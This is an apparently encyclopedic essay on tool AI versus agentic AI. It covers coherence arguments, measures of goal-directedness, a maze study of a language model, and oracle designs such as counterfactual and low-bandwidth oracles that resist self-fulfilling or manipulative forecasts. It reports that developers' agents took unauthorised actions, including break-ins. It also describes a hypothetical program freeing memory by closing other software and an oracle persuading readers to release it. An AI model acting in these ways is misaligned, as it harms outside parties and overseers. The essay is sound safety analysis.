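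Much of what Gwern calls agency also happens inside the model's computation. He counts it as a kind of action when a language model concentrates on some words of a question more than on others, but the model can do this and still only return an answer. His argument is strongest where knowledge comes from acting on the real world and no simulation is good enough. Bengio partly concedes this with his plan for an agent that chooses its own experiments, subject to a guardrail. Gwern, in turn, concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, and that building choice into every level of a system makes it harder to write and can make it much more expensive to train.

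Researchers at Google DeepMind have since given some support to both halves of his case. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that tasks that still require humans would become bottlenecks in a largely automated economy, increasing the pressure to automate them too. They also suggest that developers who run out of good training data could use data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world. These are forecasts by people who work for a developer of agents.

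### How the predictions have fared

Karnofsky changed his mind about tools before the technology had settled the question. He had once thought that the difference between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unworried about AI. After getting to know more of them, he decided that no established field had really studied the risks (Karnofsky 2016, *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*). He also gave technical reasons in a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool, and the new methods made it extremely hard to see how a program reached its conclusions. He now saw a greater risk that tools would prove infeasible, though he didn't dismiss them.

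For several years events favoured Karnofsky's original view, which in 2023 looked better than his revised one. The first general AI systems to reach a mass public answered questions, and their broad knowledge came from learning to predict text. This counts against the idea that a system must act to become widely capable.

Developers then turned to agents, which became a main line of business from 2025. AISafety.info cites OpenAI's Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser, and a feature that lets Anthropic's chatbot Claude use a computer. Second Thoughts observes that people often use the word "agent" for systems that only follow scripts, so not everything sold as an agent is one in the strict sense.

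AI systems now complete very long jobs. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 report of a run that converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That is more than 35,000 lines a day, far more than one engineer could check. They also cite OpenAI's own report of a system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. AI developers also use AI in their own research, though Genewein and colleagues write that this research has only just begun to be automated.

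| Prediction | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| General AI will be a tool by default (Karnofsky) | Right about what came first, wrong about what developers did next |
| People will let a tool act only once they are very confident that it is safe (Karnofsky) | Wrong for several leading developers |
| Developers will use early systems to help build later ones (Tallinn) | Right, though at an early stage |
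| Competition will reduce the time systems spend waiting for people (Tallinn) | Right in direction, since agents now do long jobs without approval of each step |
| Customers will prefer agents to tools (Gwern) | Developers are betting on it, but both remain in wide use |
| Systems that act will become more intelligent than those that only predict (Gwern) | Mixed, since broad knowledge came from prediction and developers added training by trial and error later |

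The second row matters most for safety. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had taken serious unauthorised actions, including break-ins at outside organisations. Developers had accepted a risk that Karnofsky thought reasonable people would avoid. On the first row, he could still reply that he was predicting the form of AGI, and people disagree about whether any existing system qualifies as AGI. Tallinn had put the probability below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, that the first AGI would be a tool of Karnofsky's kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to build an AGI of another kind.

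### Using law, liability and funding to favour tools

Companies' choices under competition don't show what they would choose under different rules. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that governments allow every AI tool that meets national safety standards and hold back AGI until someone can show how to control it. He compares this with medicines, which companies may sell only after they have measured the benefits and side effects. He wants similar numbers for AI, just as regulators already expect a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as sale, as they do for biological research that could start a pandemic.

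Tegmark defines a tool as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. That definition includes self-driving cars and present military systems, so it would permit some agents. It depends on evidence that people can control the system. For a regulator, testing for control would be more useful than checking for a banned main loop, because a company can rearrange its code to avoid the ban without changing what the system does.

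Anthony Aguirre, another physicist and the head of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks AI systems are most dangerous when they combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from such systems, so that they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Liability directly counters the economic pressure that Gwern describes. Suppose a firm can save $50,000 by dismissing its reviewers, but this adds one percentage point to the chance of a $10 million loss for its customers. The added expected loss is $100,000, so the firm gains by dismissing the reviewers only if it doesn't have to pay for the damage. Liability fails when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. Bengio relies more on funding, and hopes that governments and philanthropists will pay for an alternative that companies have little reason to develop.

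The usual objection to building only tools is that a single defector could still build an agent. AISafety.info expects that even if most AI systems remain tools, some people will build agents anyway, perhaps to create a new species or just for fun. Karnofsky now makes a similar argument about companies in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that if everyone concerned about the risks left the field, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would eagerly fill the gap. His argument is about people who leave voluntarily, whereas a law would also bind those who stayed.

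Tegmark answers that countries can adopt such laws out of self-interest. He calls the competition to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes before anyone can control the result. Once the United States and China had each restrained their own companies, they would have a reason to press other countries to do the same. His argument works only if governments share his view of the danger, because a government that expects to control its AGI will still see a benefit in winning the race.

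The number of potential defectors depends on what they would have to build. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, and a government can find and inspect the data centres they would need. But adding a loop to an available strong planner costs almost nothing. A company can watch for customers who do this if it offers the planner only through its own service, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. A policy that favours tools would therefore have to control access to the strongest planning tools, as well as the sale of agents. Controlling access would also help with the danger that worried Karnofsky most in 2011, which was that a greedy or malicious person would use a tool as intended.

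### Stored planning ability

Holding agents back while tools improve could also make the arrival of capable agents more sudden. Early writers on AI risk often pictured agents that would improve gradually. The first ones would plan badly and fail visibly, which would give people time to learn from them. If developers perfect tools for forecasting and planning first, the first agent that can consult those tools will plan well from the start. People who worry about this call it a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computers keep improving while nobody has the software to exploit them, so the software is powerful as soon as someone writes it.

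The worry extends to some safety work. Suppose researchers reduce a model's errors and so raise its planning from slightly below human level to human level. People would gain little, because they can already plan that well, but a future agent with no other source of good plans would gain a lot. Some who accept this reasoning conclude that developers should speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents with real influence appear while the tools they can use are still weak.

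So far such a stock of planning ability has had little time to build up, because developers began connecting language models to loops while the models still planned poorly, and the agents improved along with them. A good planner also lacks some of what the main loop needs, such as the means to act and the ability to notice its own mistakes, and it may have to learn the latter through practice. The overhang would be larger under a policy like Tegmark's, since he is willing to wait another couple of decades for AGI while tools advance at full speed. If the restrictions then failed, whoever broke them could give an agent 20 years of accumulated planning ability in an afternoon. The delay might still be worthwhile, because in the meantime people could have used the same tools to strengthen their defences and study how to control agents. The risk would also be smaller if the tools that advanced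 fastest answered narrow questions, such as those about protein structures, and gave an agent little help in planning anything else.

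## Whether hard problems can be solved without pursuing goals

Confining tools to narrow questions is useful only if they can answer hard ones. Some writers on AI risk have argued on mathematical grounds that a sufficiently capable system must have consistent preferences, and that a system with consistent preferences maximises something. If so, a very capable tool will be goal-directed whatever its designers intended.

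### From consistent preferences to a utility function

Suppose a program chooses which of three servers a company uses. It prefers server A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it will pay $1 for any change it prefers. Starting on A, it pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A. It has spent $3 to end up where it began, and anyone who noticed could keep charging it. The conclusion of coherence arguments, which use examples like this one, is that a competent system would not have such preferences.

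Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem extends the idea to choices between gambles. It applies to anyone who can compare any two gambles, never prefers them in a circle, treats no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and doesn't reverse a preference when the same extra possibility enters both gambles. For any such chooser there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and the chooser always takes the gamble with the highest expected utility:

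EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …,

where each p is the probability of the outcome x beside it.

Suppose the program assigns a value of 1 to a database move finished on time, 0.6 to a late one and 0 to one that loses the records. A plan with equal chances of finishing on time and finishing late is worth 0.8. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is worth 0.9, so the program chooses it. The choice is consistent with the values the program assigned, even though the company would call it reckless.

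The next step in the argument concerns systems far more intelligent than people. Such a system could have found and removed any inconsistency that people could spot in it, so it would look to them like a maximiser of expected utility. A powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function could do enormous harm. On this view, designers can choose only the utility function.

### A robot that only twitches

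Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and let a be an action it might take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets full marks at every step by doing what it does. A researcher who had published the same construction added a technical fix that keeps the system's score at zero once it departs from its usual behaviour. Otherwise, the system might gain by departing once to survive longer and score more later.

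A robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator would only twitch. Nobody could drain its money through a circle of trades, because it doesn't trade. By Shah's construction, it also perfectly maximises a utility function. If it twitches its way down a flight of stairs and breaks, the function gives the highest score to breaking at that moment. A robot built to maximise its number of twitches, however, would have a reason to avoid the stairs, protect its battery and perhaps collect spare parts. The theorem applies to both robots, but only the second is goal-directed.

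Shah later described the theorem as a way of summarising choices. A complete record of someone's preferences among 100 outcomes might have to cover all 4,950 pairs. If the preferences are consistent, 100 numbers are enough, and they also cover every possible gamble on those outcomes. The theorem places no limit on what those numbers are. In a world without chance, it does little more than rule out circular preferences, and Shah thought it strange to suppose that this rule alone could make a machine dangerous.

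Some of Shah's critics thought he had refuted a claim Yudkowsky never made. They read Yudkowsky as arguing only that a system that already has goals will pursue them as an expected utility maximiser. That claim is reasonable, but it does not weaken the case for tools, because defenders of tools deny that tools have such goals.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, argues that what matters is whether it is a good idea to model a system as a maximiser. It isn't for a robot that twitches at random, because only someone who already knew each twitch could write down the function it maximises.

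### Pressure towards consistency

Any behaviour fits some utility function, but some behaviours may still be much more likely than others. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's point about the twitching creature but argues that coherence still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. A system that already cares about several things, and notices that it is wasting money on them, has a reason to make its preferences coherent. This argument is about what is likely, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

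In 2026 Yudkowsky objected that training creates pressure to pursue goals. He argued that training which grades systems on later results will penalize any strategy that goes round in circles, as natural selection does with animals, so preferences for odd sequences of actions would not survive. He cited the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which had worked effectively towards a result.

In the discussion that followed, one participant separated two steps that Yudkowsky had combined. The first is to show that a system cares about outcomes, and the second is to infer from that that a highly competent version will seek resources and resist interference. Coherence arguments support the second step, but Yudkowsky's point about training supports the first only for systems trained on results.

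The same participant imagined a class of teenagers on a pretend stock exchange who don't care about the pretend money and only want prices to show their favourite numbers. They would leave easy profits untaken. Someone answered that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to those who traded sensibly. That is true if pupils who trade badly lose their influence and at least a few pupils want to win. Likewise, training makes a system goal-directed only if it rewards reaching goals, and LawZero's predictor is an attempt to avoid such rewards.

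### Goals as a human choice

Shah set aside the mathematical argument but still expected developers to build goal-directed systems, because people want machines that achieve their goals. Such systems can also find solutions that nobody had thought of, which he considered a strong reason to build them. He gave less weight to the fact that humans, the most intelligent beings known, pursue goals, because evolution produced them through a crude search and developers can use other methods.

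He concluded from this that if capable systems had to have goals for mathematical reasons, researchers could only try to make those goals good. But if the goals come from human decisions, researchers can also look for designs that do the same work without goals and persuade developers to use them. Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, suggested several such designs.

One system that Shah listed would follow instructions with common sense. If told to move the database, it would start the move but wouldn't prevent the staff from cancelling it, because it would have learned that people don't want that. Shah thought a system could learn such norms more easily than it could learn human values, since most people pick up norms very accurately. He also listed corrigible AI, which tries to help people and accepts their corrections, and Drexler's services. One service might spend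 an hour planning the move, and another might spend an hour on the next step and leave notes for its successor.

Some of these designs still have goals. A service that plans for an hour may be goal-directed for that hour, and Shah warned elsewhere that a very powerful search over a single day would probably be unsafe. But none of the designs has one fixed goal that governs everything the system does over the long term. Shah claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule these designs out, not that he knew how to build them.

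A reader proposed extracting an AI's model of the world and letting people browse it, which would be closer to a pure tool. A researcher could look up Alzheimer's disease and find it explained through a few simpler concepts, or describe an imaginary political campaign and see how journalists and voters would probably react. The system would contain a great deal of knowledge without pursuing any goals. Nobody has shown how to make a large model this easy to read.

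Wei Dai doubted that the alternatives were any more promising than goal-directed agents. He gave three reasons.

| Dai's reason | Shah's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers have a theory of goal-directed agents and would have to start afresh with the alternatives | An adequate design without a formal theory will probably do, and there may be no time for more |
| Agents are economically efficient without extra effort, while the alternatives must be made both safe and efficient | A system that might cause a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, if developers can be convinced of the risk |
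| Alternatives that keep people involved inherit human weaknesses, such as being easy to manipulate | An agent's goal also has to come from people |

Dai replied that an agent's goal could come from idealised humans, meaning people as they would be with more knowledge and time to think. Shah agreed that this might avoid some human weaknesses. Dai concluded that the two approaches were "roughly equally (un)promising in aggregate".

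His point about efficiency has held up best. Shah himself called it a significant consideration, and companies have since invested heavily in agents. The advantage in theory has shrunk, because Bengio and colleagues have begun to work out a formal safety argument for a predictor without goals. Shah also became less confident that developers would need something other than reinforcement learning to build very capable systems, so he came to think such systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he still didn't consider the question settled.

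### Long tasks and unforeseen obstacles

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) reached a similar conclusion in 2023 without using a theorem about preferences. He argued that an AI's success at long, difficult tasks goes together with its "wanting" things. A system wants an outcome, in his sense, if it keeps steering towards it despite obstacles, regardless of what, if anything, it feels.

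Long tasks bring more surprises than any designer can list. The company's move might run into an expired password, a supplier's new file format, and 300 invoices that a clerk has kept in a private spreadsheet. A fixed script would stop at the first problem. A system that reliably finishes must find some way past each one, which is what Soares means by wanting the job finished. He thought it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a system to get much better at such tasks without coming to want more in this sense.

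A high success rate on long, unpredictable jobs is evidence that a system persists when it meets obstacles. Suppose a job involves ten unforeseen obstacles, and the system must overcome all of them to finish. If it has a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each one, independently of the others, it finishes about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To finish 90 per cent of the time, it needs about a 99 per cent chance on each.

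This makes Soares's claim hard to deny, but it limits what follows from it. A system that persistently moves invoices need not want to survive or acquire power. It may persist only within its permissions and stop when told to. The argument also covers only tasks with unforeseen obstacles. It doesn't cover writing a long novel, which takes thousands of consistent choices but faces no interference from outside the text.

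One of Soares's readers used novels to test the idea. He gave a 70 per cent chance that by December 2025 an AI would write novels that judges preferred to a randomly chosen bookshop novel at least half the time. He was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, a system as tool-like as the language model GPT-4 could do it. But he didn't know how to measure "tool-like" in a way that both sides would accept. Another participant answered that this was almost the whole disagreement, and that settling it would take many more scientific insights.

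### Whether the model or the scaffold persists

The same reader thought most persistence would come from the scaffold around the model. A scaffold can prompt a model to make a plan, criticise it, carry out a step, summarise the result and begin again. If the model stops because a password has expired, the scaffold prompts it again for the next step. The combined system persists, although each call to the model ends after it produces text.

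Whether a system can solve hard problems without pursuing goals depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A calculator has no preferences about anything beyond its keys, but an engineer can put it inside a machine that trades shares to make money. The whole machine then pursues a goal, though the calculator hasn't changed. A user can play the same role as the surrounding machine. If an engineer asks a chatbot for help each time a project stalls, the persistence comes from the engineer.

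This reply preserves the claim that a model can contribute to hard, long tasks without a lasting goal. It doesn't make the whole system safe, since the trading machine can still ruin a shareholder even if the model inside it has no lasting goal. The distinction matters more to designers, who can remove the scaffold and keep a capable tool if the persistence comes from the scaffold. If it comes from the model, the model may still push towards a result within a single answer after the scaffold is removed.

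Training can move persistence from the scaffold into the model. When developers reward a model for completing long jobs, it learns to notice failures and try again without a reminder. Researchers could measure how much persistence the model has learned by giving it the simplest possible scaffold, adding new obstacles and counting how often it recovers. The reply to Soares gets weaker as models need less scaffolding.

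Shah had offered a system that imitates people as an example of an agent without goals. Dai objected that people pursue goals, so a system that imitates them in situations it hasn't seen must apparently do the same kind of calculation. Shah answered that the goal is still the person's. If the person changes goals, a good imitator changes too, and it has no reason to protect the old goal. This holds if the system keeps learning from the person. A fixed copy, trained while the person wanted one thing, may keep pursuing it after the person has changed their mind.

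### Putting a number on goal-directedness

These disputes would be easier to settle if people could measure goal-directedness. Levine thinks it is right to say that a calculator or a compiler has no goals, but increasingly unhelpful to say the same of AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. He calls for definitions precise enough that people could measure a system's goals and beliefs, or show that it has none.

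In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of goal-directedness called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It builds on work by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and compares two predictions of a system's behaviour, one that assumes the system has a goal and one that treats all available actions as equally likely.

For a single choice among k actions, the score is the average of

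log₂(q(a) / (1/k)),

where a is the action the system takes and q(a) is the probability that the supposed goal gave to that action. To calculate q, the researcher sets

q(a) ∝ exp(β × U(a)),

where U(a) is how well the action serves the supposed goal and β is how strongly the system seems to pursue it. The researcher picks the β that predicts best. "Maximum entropy" means that, among all behaviours that serve the goal equally well on average, the measure assumes the most random one. It then gives no credit for habits that have nothing to do with the goal.

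Suppose a program at a crossroads can move in four directions, one of which leads to the square it may be aiming for. The table gives its score if it spreads the rest of its moves evenly over the other three directions.

| Moves towards the square | Score, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 90% | 1.37 |
| 50% | 0.21 |
| 25%, as chance predicts | 0 |

The twitching robot scores about zero for any goal of this kind. But if a researcher can count "doing exactly what it does" as a system's goal, every predictable system gets the top score, which repeats the problem with Shah's construction. The researcher therefore has to consider only goals about outcomes, such as where the program ends up.

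Researchers must change a system's surroundings to find out whether a goal explains its behaviour, because a good score in familiar surroundings isn't enough to show this. A thermostat connected to a heater would score perfectly, but if it were connected to an air conditioner instead, it would turn on the cooling when the room was already cold.

A low score may also mean that a system tried and failed. In Levine's example, a drone whose map wrongly marks a motorway as the delivery address will put a pizza down in traffic, although its goal is harmless. Everitt and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2025 by judging language models relative to their abilities. As an invented example, suppose a model converts a table correctly 95 per cent of the time and checks one correctly just as often. If it used both abilities fully, it should manage the two together about 90 per cent of the time. If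 it manages only 60 per cent, lack of ability doesn't explain the difference. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The model saw the whole grid as text. The researchers made 300 grids, which measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floor to complete mazes. They ran the model ten times on each grid and compared its moves with the best possible ones.

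The model did worse in harder grids. The share of its moves that were best fell from 97 per cent in the smallest grids to 79 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floor to 67 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's moves depended more on the goal than on how a particular grid looked.

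When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its mistakes were moves towards the key. Given two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games that keys are worth having. The model can therefore pursue an intermediate goal when it needs to, but it sometimes also pursues one that serves no purpose.

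They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. They placed the goal and the model's own position roughly right and the walls less well. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been the best moves on the grid the probes recovered. Some of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the maze, as with the drone.

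Overall, the recovered grid predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did. The fit improved when the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions, but a looser standard would raise the score anyway. Changing the activity in a single layer also didn't change what the model did, so the probes may be reading information that the model doesn't use in that form.

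Other probes were used to read the model's plans. Just before the model's first move, they predicted it correctly 66 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Before the model had begun to reason in text, they recovered its exact first five moves about 7 per cent of the time, against 0.1 per cent by chance, so some rough plan already existed at that point.

The experiment shows that a language model can pursue a goal someone gives it, though imperfectly. It provides little evidence about whether the model has goals of its own, because the goal was in the prompt. It also doesn't show that solving mazes requires goal-directedness. To test that, researchers would have to compare versions of one model trained with and without reward, and see whether ability and goal-directedness rise together.

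### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

Scientific predictors are the clearest examples of high ability without goals. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its chemical units, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. It learned mainly from shapes that laboratories had already measured. It doesn't try to affect any protein, laboratory or person. But biologists had chosen the problem and spent decades on the measurements, so they had already done much of the goal-directed work. This fits Gwern's argument about the value of chosen data.

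Language models showed that prediction could also produce broad ability. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Prediction can even produce something like planning. Arghal and colleagues cite a model that was trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello but formed an internal representation of the board and used it. They also cite studies in which language models chose a later word before writing the words that led up to it.

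These models were much worse at finishing long jobs. Developers then trained them further with rewards, often on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or code that has to pass tests. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had greatly improved a text predictor's mathematics, even without human examples of good reasoning. Models across the industry then improved rapidly on long tasks.

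That order of events favours Soares, but it isn't a controlled test. Companies also made their models larger, let them reason for longer and improved their scaffolds. Training by reward can strengthen skills that models have already learned from prediction, so it is hard to say how much of the new ability depends on reward. MONA, which rewards each step for its expected usefulness, suggests that training by reward needn't encourage every kind of long-term aim.

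Shah pointed out a limit on this kind of training. Using trial and error to teach a system to run a company would mean letting it run many companies, each for years. He expected developers to need some other method for such a system, which might not make it goal-directed. Recent models have completed long tasks partly by applying skills learned on shorter ones, so the limit has been less severe than it looked. It still applies to work whose results take years to appear.

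### Computation and action

Many recent AI successes needed no action outside a computer. Genewein and colleagues list several in mathematics and science, along with software tasks.

| Result | What it needed besides calculation |
|---|---|
| Proofs of open mathematical problems, some in a form that a program can check | Nothing |
| Faster methods of multiplying matrices | Running and timing trial programs |
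| Converting a 500,000-line program to another language | Editing files and running tests |
| Suggesting new uses for existing drugs | Laboratory experiments to confirm the suggestions |

The mathematical results are the most relevant to this dispute. A system can search hard for a proof, meet dead ends and try again without affecting anything outside the problem. It is goal-directed in that it keeps working towards a proof, but it can do this without having any goal for the outside world. Karnofsky's defenders can fairly call such a system a tool, though Soares can fairly reply that it had to overcome obstacles and may apply the same persistence to a live database in its next task.

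A tool confined to one problem could also learn to affect the computer it runs on. One of Shah's readers described how a chess program might learn to shut down other software, even if it had no information about that software. If the program's search fills the computer's memory, the operating system may close something else to free space. The program can then search more positions and win more often, so training would reinforce filling the memory. No chess program is known to have done this, and a fixed memory limit would prevent it. Designers of a closed tool therefore need to limit the computing resources it can use, as well as what it can send out.

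The claim that tools are easier to build than agents is better supported for some tasks than for others. For questions with plentiful data and clear answers, developers have already built excellent tools by training models only to predict, without first solving the problem of giving a machine good goals. For long tasks with unforeseen obstacles, nobody has shown that training on prediction alone works as well as following it with training on reward. A company that wants the best possible answers about its database will probably buy a model trained in both ways and allow it only to answer questions. This is an easy way to get a tool, but the model may have learned the same persistence as an agent.

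## Whether people can safely rely on answers and plans they cannot fully check

A company that only lets its model answer questions still has to decide which answers to act on. False answers are the obvious danger, but an accurate prediction can also do harm if announcing it causes the predicted event.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an AI system how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. If the paper prints a low figure, most depositors stay calm and the true chance is 20 per cent. If it prints a high figure, they rush to the bank and the true chance is 99 per cent. The system could therefore answer either 20 or 99 per cent and be right. Such predictions are called self-fulfilling, because people's reactions to them make them true.

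Developers often train forecasters to minimise squared error, (p − Y)², where p is the announced probability and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When the announced probability is also the true one, the expected error is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This is 0.16 for the announcement of 20 per cent and 0.0099 for that of 99 per cent. A nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one, and the forecast itself can make a run nearly certain. Training for accuracy therefore favours announcing the run, even though nobody gave the system a goal about banks.

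Squared error normally encourages honesty. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes. But that guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens without this assumption. In their version of the bank run, the true chance after an announcement of p is

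f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

An announcement is accurate only at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, where f(p) = p. Applying squared error to the formula gives these results:

| Announced chance of a run | True chance afterwards | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which is both harmful and false. Exaggerating the risk improves its score because the announcement pushes depositors towards a run.

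Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. If an event has only two outcomes and designers know how strongly forecasts can influence it, they can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But such a rule must penalize the same mistake enormously more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on it might forecast badly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In 948 random simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

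### Scoring an answer that nobody reads

One remedy is to reward the system only when its answer can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a counterfactual oracle. A machine occasionally hides the answer from everyone, waits to see what happens, and scores the answer automatically. On all other occasions the system receives nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. Its reward is

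R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is what actually happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the machine hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore

P(hidden) × (expected value of S(F, o) when the answer is hidden).

The system's answer can't affect the probability that it will be hidden or, if it is hidden, the value of F. The system can therefore improve only its estimate of what happens when nobody reads the answer, and a proper scoring rule rewards it for reporting that estimate honestly.

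Suppose the bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing, and the machine hides one answer in 100. With squared error, the expected reward is

−0.01 × [0.3(1 − o)² + 0.7o²],

which is highest at o = 0.3. Announcing 99 per cent would gain the system nothing, since the panic would occur only when it received no reward. The same reasoning removes any benefit from an answer that persuades its readers to release the system, provided that it can't manipulate the automatic scoring.

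The answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. If depositors find a forecast of 30 per cent reassuring and the true chance falls to 20 per cent, the forecast is wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted amount. For a company that would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate for that company, but nothing in the network's training steered it towards that figure.

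For warnings, this shortcoming can be an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which proposes a variant of the design, observes that people who ask about future risks want to act on the predictions and so make them false. A counterfactual oracle can report how bad a flood would be if nobody prepared for it. The paper's variant hides answers only in the model that the system uses for planning, so people don't have to give up any real answers.

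In the original design, the machine must actually hide the answer on some occasions, which limits the questions people can ask. A doctor who asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. Staff also mustn't ask a second copy of the system the same question on those occasions, because the first copy could anticipate this and would then predict a world in which people act on the second copy's answer.

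### Restricting the answer or the reasoning behind it

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which chooses from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. The company moving its database might give it 32 conversion scripts and ask which will cause the fewest errors. The system can't send a persuasive essay or a hidden program, because it can only return a number from 1 to 32.

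Restricting a system to a short list of answers limits manipulation but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. A system that can only answer "run" or "no run" can still start a run by predicting one. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They also warn against combining answers. Two choices from lists of 32 options can specify any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous even if every item on both lists is safe. The system gains nothing by spreading a plan over several answers if the company scores each answer before asking for the next and rewards the system for that answer alone.

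The reader of Shah's essay who proposed a browsable model of the world also suggested a non-consequentialist oracle, which would search its knowledge for a fixed number of steps and return its best guess without modelling the effects of that guess. Deliberate manipulation requires predicting how an answer will affect people, so this system couldn't do it. It could still start a bank run by accident, and it would do poorly on any question where its own influence matters. The reader considered how to build such an oracle an open question.

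A system might instead take its influence into account without trying to use it. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers an oracle that optimises its prediction but not the prediction's effect on the world, and suggests that training on historical data could produce one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts. A simple one announces a probability, works out how likely the event would be given that announcement, announces the new probability, and repeats. In their example of a bank run, starting from 50 per cent eventually leads to a forecast of 10 per cent, while starting from 70 per cent leads to 90. An arbitrary first guess therefore decides whether a run is likely, even though the procedure has no preference for one.

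### Treating the published answer as an action

LawZero's design leaves that decision to people. Bengio and colleagues require their predictor to treat a published answer as an intervention, an outside change to the world. Without this rule, it might take a printed forecast of 99 per cent as evidence that the bank was already in trouble. With it, the forecast can change only the predictor's estimates of what happens afterwards. The scaffold then looks for a figure q that satisfies

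q = Q(run | someone publishes q),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. In the newspaper's example, both 20 and 99 per cent qualify. The scaffold chooses between them using criteria that people have written and audited, so it could publish 20 per cent because a bank run does more harm. If no figure qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest.

This makes the choice visible, which is better than leaving it to training. But whoever writes the criteria influences depositors, even if every published figure is accurate. The predictor must also know how people react to forecasts. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy examples of self-fulfilling predictions to its training data, but experiments would have to test whether what it learns from them applies to real banks.

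### Forecasts for each possible decision

Some forecasts make themselves false instead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50 per cent is wrong because officials act on it and prevent the infections, while a lower forecast is wrong because they don't act and many people are infected.

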